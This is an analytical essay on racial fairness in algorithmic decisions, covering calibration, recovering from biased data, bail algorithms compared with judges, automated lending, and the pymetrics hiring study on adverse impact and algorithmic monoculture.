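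Calibration can also hide deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who detains anyone with a risk above 30 per cent, in a population where 20 per cent of both Black and white people reoffend. The official uses past arrests to divide Black people into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores arrests for white people and scores them all at 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the official detains only Black people. An auditor who tested only calibration would find nothing wrong, but a large gap in false positive rates would give them reason to investigate.

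Mayson and Hellman disagree less than they seem to, since Mayson would also address fairness when the court decides how to respond to a score. But when a label such as "high risk" leads more or less directly to detention, it is hard to treat the label as only a statement of belief, and Hellman's question seems the right one.

### When a constraint corrects the records

Mayson also argues that equalising outputs produces a model that "neither reflects the data nor any demonstrable reality". Mayson warns that the size of the skew is unknown, but Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a correction can sometimes work without that information.

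A hypothetical employer has records on 600 people from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group have strong qualifications. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people with strong qualifications and 20 per cent of the others are good at the job. Past managers judged group A correctly but marked a random half of B's good workers as bad. Of the 100 people in B with strong qualifications, 80 are good at the job, but only 40 are recorded as good.

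| Hiring rule | Mistakes, judged by the records | Mistakes, judged by the truth | Share of recorded good workers hired: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong-looking people from A, nobody from B | 170 | 220 | 80% | 0% |
| Strong-looking people from both groups | 190 | 160 | 80% | 80% |
| Nobody | 350 | 400 | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary algorithm that can tell the groups apart will choose the first rule because it fits the records best. If the algorithm must also hire the same share of recorded good workers from each group, a constraint known as equal opportunity, the first rule is no longer allowed. The best remaining rule is the second, which makes fewer real mistakes. The employer's decisions become more accurate, even though the employer doesn't know that the managers mislabelled half of B's good workers.

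It works for two reasons. First, the managers' mistakes were random, so the good workers who remain in B's records are a fair sample of B's good workers, and the second rule selects 80 per cent of them, as it should. Second, if the algorithm rejected everyone in B, it would have to reject everyone in A too, where the data are reliable and the errors would be obvious.

Blum and Stangl's theorem covers missing records as well as wrong ones. Let r be B's share of the population, and let η, which must be below one half, be the chance that even the best rule is wrong about a person. The records keep a share β₊ of B's good workers and β₋ of the others, and then mislabel a share ν of the remaining good workers as bad. The best rule on the true data is also the best equal-opportunity rule on the biased data if

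(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone fits the records better, and if the second fails, accepting everyone fits them better. In the example, the two sums are 0.40 and 0.65. When B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold for any degree of these biases short of losing or mislabelling all the relevant records.

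Other corrections are less robust. Reweighting works in the example, where B has 50 recorded good workers out of 200 and A has 300 out of 600. Counting each of B's 50 three times makes the shares equal and leads the algorithm to hire B's strong-looking people. But reweighting can fail when two biases cancel out in the totals. Suppose 100 of B's 400 members are good, half of those 100 get the wrong label, and two thirds of the other 300 are missing. The records then show 50 good workers out of 200, which is the correct share of one in four, so reweighting changes nothing.

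Requiring equal false positive rates as well as equal opportunity fails whenever some labels are wrong. In the example, the correct rule would appear to have a false positive rate of 40 per cent in B and 20 per cent in A, because many of B's good workers are labelled bad. Hiring equal shares of each group would work in the example, but can fail when good workers are missing from the records. If half the workers in each group are good and half of B's good workers are missing, a perfect rule will select a third of the workers recorded in B and half of those recorded in A.

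Which error rate to equalise depends on how the records are wrong. If police miss some white reoffenders at random, the ones they catch are still a fair sample of white reoffenders, so the false negative rate is more reliable. If police arrest innocent Black people at random, the people they leave alone are still a fair sample of the innocent, so the false positive rate is more reliable. ProPublica's measure would suit the second case.

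The theorem addresses Mayson's point about the size of the skew, but it relies on Blum and Stangl's assumption that the two groups truly have equal base rates, which is hard to know. If the managers had been right and B really did have fewer good workers, the first column of mistakes in the table would be the correct one, and the constraint would raise mistakes from 170 to 190. The records would be identical whether the managers were right or wrong, as in the earlier arrest scenarios.

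Mayson is therefore right that an equality constraint does not fit the data, but wrong to suggest that it can never fit reality better. Surveys of drug use give some support for assuming equal base rates of marijuana possession, but there is no such evidence for robbery, where a constraint could introduce a new error. The assumption that mistakes are random is also a strong one. If managers overlooked good workers mostly when their applications looked weak, the good workers on record would not be a representative sample of all good workers.

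Sharma and Deshpande (2023) extended the result in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proving that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original setting. The conditions are still sufficient when some people are harder to predict than others, as long as the chance of error stays below a fixed limit under one half. With arbitrary data, the method can recover the best decisions if the algorithm is allowed to decline to judge uncertain cases, which could go to a human reviewer. Another version covers any family of rules, provided that small changes to the data would not change which rule is best and the bias is within certain limits. In all these versions, the best rule on the true data must already satisfy equal opportunity.

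Repeated bias is harder to correct. Sharma and Deshpande consider data that are repeatedly distorted in the same way, as might happen if a lender kept retraining its model on records shaped by earlier decisions. If every round loses some of B's negative records, recovery eventually becomes impossible. When r is a quarter, η is 20 per cent and each round loses up to a tenth of those records, their formula cannot guarantee recovery after 13 rounds. They also write that their models of bias are too simple to represent historical discrimination truthfully. No experiment described here has shown a constraint recovering the truth from real arrest or credit records, so the theorem is best read as proof that correction is possible, not as a recommendation for a particular court or bank.

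### American law in 2026

American law makes some of these corrections risky. Mayson explains that a claim under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause requires intentional differential treatment. Some civil rights statutes also cover disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to one group from a neutral rule. Setting a separate threshold for each race is openly differential treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Before that ruling, Hellman argued that the law left more room for using race inside algorithms than developers assumed. It is less clear how courts would treat a model that used race only during training and then applied one rule to everyone.

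Federal agencies have also retreated from disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers under the Civil Rights Act. One way they can win is by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less racial impact, but which the employer refuses to adopt. This gives companies a reason to compare several models before choosing one, since models with the same overall accuracy often make mistakes about different people. If two models are each right about 160 of 200 applicants, but one rejects 60 per cent of group B and the other 45 per cent, the employer can choose the second and apply it to everyone without looking at race, although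 someone must know the applicants' race to compare the models. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so if the recorded base rates differ, even the least discriminatory model will have a gap on at least one measure unless it predicts perfectly.

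## Whether algorithms widen or narrow the gaps left by human decisions

A model with a racial gap in its predictions may still be an improvement if the people it replaces produce a larger one. In August 2018, more than a hundred civil rights organisations said that courts should not use risk assessment tools when deciding whom to release before trial. But Mayson expects judges' own predictions to produce larger and less visible racial gaps than the tools do.

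People tend to give too much weight to whatever stands out to them, such as the current charge or their own past experience. Experiments have found unconscious racial bias in many parts of criminal justice, and Mayson sees no reason why judges' predictions should be exempt. She also cites a 2016 review of parole and probation tools, which found that structured assessments were more accurate than unstructured ones. Judges have little time to correct a first impression, since bail hearings last two to five minutes according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

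Some of Mayson's other evidence is less favourable to algorithms. Dressel and Farid found that untrained people predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS. Green and Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's predictions still did worse than the algorithm, so a court that uses a tool only for advice may lose much of the tool's accuracy. Mayson also warns that adding a score to a judge's own prediction could compound the disparities in both.

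### Judges and algorithms in New York

New York City assigns bail judges by a rotating calendar, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random. Researchers can therefore compare strict judges with lenient ones who see similar defendants.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated replacing New York City's bail judges with a model. In the simulation, the model could reduce crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. With better predictions, a city can release low-risk people whom judges would have jailed, and it can accept a smaller reduction in crime or jailing to make detention rates more equal.

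Arnold, Dobbie and Hull instead compared how often judges release Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. They counted missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime as misconduct. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved, so the researchers estimated it from differences between judges.

Suppose that among Black defendants, 30 per cent of those released by judges with a 70 per cent release rate commit misconduct, compared with 36 per cent of those released by judges with an 85 per cent release rate. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 42 per cent for all Black defendants. Out of every 100, the stricter judges therefore release 21 of the 42 who would commit misconduct (50 per cent) and 49 of the 58 who would not (84 per cent). Repeating the calculation for white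 defendants makes it possible to compare release rates for Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found that 87 per cent of judges discriminated against Black defendants by their measure. Stricter judges and those who saw a smaller share of Black defendants had larger gaps. Differences in criminal history, type of charge and other recorded facts accounted for about a sixth of the average gap.

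In a companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the measure to two models that did not use race. The data covered 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013. They set both models to recommend release for 73 per cent of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

| Who decides | White minus Black release rate | Same gap, for equal misconduct potential |
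|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Machine learning model | 10.4 points | 7.9 points |
| Simpler model, resembling a widely used tool | 9.1 points | 6.7 points |

By this measure, either model would have widened the gap if the city had followed its recommendations. That is evidence against Mayson's expectation, at least for New York.

Most of the racial gap in the machine learning model's release rates is among defendants who would commit misconduct. The researchers' estimates imply that the model would release about 65 per cent of white defendants in this group and 49 per cent of Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap is only two or three percentage points.

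The researchers estimate that 43.6 per cent of all Black defendants and 34.6 per cent of all white defendants would commit misconduct if released. When rates differ this much, a calibrated score will usually treat the two groups' future offenders differently, as in the COMPAS dispute. A judge who decided by tossing a coin would have no racial gap, so part of the judges' advantage may come from predicting less well. Misconduct also includes rearrest, so if police arrest Black defendants more readily, some people with the same "misconduct potential" would have behaved differently.

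These results are compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of what a city could achieve if it used better predictions to reduce disparity. The models in the table were not designed to reduce disparity.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) shows how a developer could try to narrow such gaps. In the study, a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Each input can contribute to this gap. For example, if Black defendants average half a conviction more than white defendants who would behave the same way, and the model adds two points of risk per conviction, that input adds one point to the gap.

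The researchers subtract such differences from the inputs before training the model. Their corrected model had no gap and reduced the average squared error by 12.1 per cent. They attribute the gain in accuracy to a separate correction for outcomes that were unobserved because judges had detained the defendants. The method explicitly uses race to adjust the inputs, so courts might consider it unlawful differential treatment.

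In another simulation, the researchers gave the most discriminatory judges separate release quotas for Black and white defendants, which reduced the average gap by 36 per cent.

### How judges use the scores

Courts usually give a risk score to a judge, who may ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

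Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that release rates rose only slightly and judges gradually went back to their old habits. Judges in rural, mostly white areas changed their practices more than judges elsewhere.

If courts use a tool to different degrees, a racial gap can emerge even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose 80 per cent of white defendants are in rural courts, 80 per cent of Black defendants are in city courts, and all courts release 60 per cent of defendants. After a reform, rural judges release 75 per cent and city judges 62 per cent. The release rate is then 72.4 per cent for white defendants and 64.6 per cent for Black defendants. Stevenson found no effect of the tool on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for regional trends.

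Judges may also respond to the same score differently depending on the defendant. In a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in only some cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 50 per cent in borderline cases, perhaps because it protected the judge from blame if the defendant went on to commit a violent crime. But some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew.

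The effect of algorithms on racial gaps varies from place to place. A pretrial tool in Indiana predicted less accurately for Black defendants than for white ones, but researchers found no evidence that its effect on release decisions differed by race. Arnold and colleagues write that the wider research, including work by Stevenson and Albright, has found mixed effects on both racial gaps and accuracy.

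### Automated lending

In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied American mortgages that a government-backed company guaranteed against default. The lender paid for this guarantee according to a fixed schedule, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. If two borrowers fell in the same part of the schedule but paid different interest rates, default risk could not explain the difference.

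Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more for mortgages than other borrowers. Racial gaps were generally similar at online lenders that relied on algorithms and at other lenders, though the online lenders had smaller gaps on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. An algorithm can remove a loan officer's prejudice and still charge more to people who are less likely to shop around. If those people are disproportionately Black or Hispanic, the gap will remain.

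Automation did more to narrow the gap in the Paycheck Protection Program, under which the US government guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found that Black-owned businesses were more likely than others to get loans from online lenders with automated systems. When small banks automated their lending, they also lent to more Black-owned businesses.

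The government bore the risk, so lenders had little need to predict who would repay. The software mostly had to process applications and check that they met the rules. It could therefore replace a loan officer's discretion without learning from old repayment records. This is encouraging evidence about automation, but we can infer little from it about models that decide who is creditworthy.

### Four million job applications

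Researchers who study hiring have usually had to invent applicants or work with a single employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real decisions from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions.

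Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played the games from how random people in its database played them. The model scored applicants from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, who made up 58.2 per cent of applicants on average. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

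The label therefore recorded whether someone already worked in the role, not how well they did the job. If an employer had rarely hired Black people, few of the 50 examples might be Black. The games did not ask about race, but game play could still be a proxy for it. But pymetrics tried to remove racial gaps from each model before using it, and outside researchers confirmed this for seven models in a study pymetrics funded.

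### The four-fifths rule

American regulators look for "adverse impact" by comparing each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups together, the test statistic is

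z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

The difference is significant if z is at least 1.96 in size.

Across all of pymetrics's positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black, 53.3 per cent of Asian, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic and 58.3 per cent of white applications. The lowest rate, for Black applications, is 0.90 of the highest, for white applications, so the pooled figures pass the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion earlier.

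Pooling can hide gaps in particular jobs, though. Suppose 200 Black and 200 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) | 0.83 |
| Finance | 70 (35%) | 100 (50%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 190 (47.5%) | 200 (50%) | 0.95 |

The finance job fails the test, with a z-score of about 3 in absolute value, but the combined figures look fine. American guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and corrected for the large number of tests.

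| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6 per cent) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Almost a third of Black applicants (30.7 per cent) applied to at least one of the 82 positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the figure as 26 per cent of Black applicants, but in the paper 26 per cent is the share of applications. If the models had recommended everyone at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

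Adverse impact against Black applicants varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7 per cent of computing and mathematical positions but 3.1 per cent of sales positions. Bommasani and colleagues also considered race and sex together, and found that 43.8 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

These results are strong evidence that a vendor can pass a pooled test while many of its models fail individually, but weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Race is missing for about 60 per cent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data to make them undercount failures, partly because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who reported their race scored differently from those who did not. The records also end in 2022, so they don't cover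 newer tools, such as the language models that now read résumés.

The records also do not show what caused the gaps. The choice of current employees, the games and differences in who applied could all have contributed. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of job performance, so they could not tell whether the models chose good workers or whether a fairer model would have worked as well. Both questions would matter in a disparate-impact case.

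Stanford HAI's summary goes further and says the tools increase racial bias. The data cannot show this, because they include no comparable decisions made without the tools. Bommasani and colleagues mention that the earlier audit of 83,000 invented applications found discrimination against Black names in 7 per cent of positions. But that audit compared fictitious applicants with equal qualifications, so its figure is not a human baseline for the 10.6 per cent here.

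### Rejection by every employer

Most people in the pymetrics records applied only once, but more than half a million applied at least twice. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10 per cent from all four. Among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4 per cent from all ten.

If each application had an independent 41.8 per cent chance of rejection, the overall average, these figures would be about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. This rough calculation ignores differences between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for these differences and still found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce. However, only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 per cent figure represents about 21 people.

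The pymetrics system made it likely that an applicant rejected for one position would be rejected for others. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so two models that gave similar weight to the same traits would tend to reject the same person. Different companies also shared 42 of the models, and an applicant who failed at one company would fail at any other that used the same model.

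Bommasani and colleagues also examined the audit of 83,000 invented applications, where employers used a mixture of people and software, and found that repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. They suggest that repeated rejection beyond chance may be distinctive of a shared vendor. But the audit's designers had made the résumés equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so independent human recruiters would also tend to reject some of the same people. Without a measure of ability, researchers cannot tell how much of the repeated rejection among real applicants came from the shared vendor.

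Applicants can reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere by applying more widely. When the researchers ran 939 people's results through 495 models, at least 52 models recommended each person. But nobody applies to every job. When the researchers limited people to positions like those they had already applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 per cent. It would have taken ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

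### What changes when employers share a vendor

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, has long objected to such "algorithmic monoculture". If employers use different methods, someone unfairly rejected by one can try another, but a shared algorithm repeats the mistake. Creel argues that people shut out everywhere could reasonably reject the system if there were an alternative that placed little burden on employers, such as adding some randomness to each firm's screening.

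Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If every firm ranks candidates in the same order, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms with one job each. If the firms share one random ranking, a given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in two of the six possible orders. If each firm uses its own random ranking, that candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 combinations, so the chance of ending up without a job is one in three either way.

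If every available algorithm ranked some racial group at the bottom, having all decision-makers share one would guarantee that group's exclusion, while using several might not. If no algorithm were that biased, sharing one would guarantee that no group was completely excluded, while using several could still exclude a group by chance. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination.

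This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture must leave more people unemployed, but complete exclusion is an extreme case. A moderate bias shared by every employer is a more realistic worry. Suppose 100 employers each hire one person from two equally large and equally able groups, and each algorithm is equally likely to give group B a 40 or a 60 per cent chance of the job. With 100 separate algorithms, B will get close to 50 jobs. With one shared algorithm, B will get about 40 or about 60. B's average is the same in both cases, but a shared algorithm makes a bad result much more likely. Using several vendors would not help if their algorithms all learned the same bias from similar records.

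Hedden and Raghavan also model firms that hire the best remaining candidate, whereas pymetrics rejected everyone below a fixed score. They accept that getting past the screen can have some value, such as interview practice, but doubt that it matters much unless it changes who gets a job.

Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by a different objection, that several algorithms together may contain more information than one. Firms that use different methods are also more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidates, which could help groups that employers have rarely hired. One algorithm that combined many rankings could keep some of these benefits, but they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

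### Why the comparisons disagree

The racial gap left by human decisions differs from place to place. An algorithm that leaves a gap of eight points will widen the disparity in a city whose judges leave four and narrow it in a city whose judges leave twelve. Another city therefore cannot predict its own results from New York's figures.

The labels also differ. The bail models predicted an outcome that included rearrest, while the pymetrics models identified people who resembled current staff. The pandemic lending software had little to predict, which may be why automation helped there.

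Removing a loan officer's discretion can help when the officer's judgement is the main source of unfairness, as it seems to have done in pandemic lending. If a court or employer keeps human discretion, people may follow the algorithm selectively. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following hiring algorithms led firms to better or less traditional candidates, but also work by Bursell and Roumbanis in which human judgements made with algorithmic recommendations were more discriminatory than those made without them.

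A court could test its own tool by showing the score to judges in a random half of cases and comparing release rates by race. This would measure the tool's effect as judges use it, which neither a simulation nor an audit of the scores can do. The court would need a better measure of defendants' behaviour than rearrest to learn whether any remaining gap was justified.
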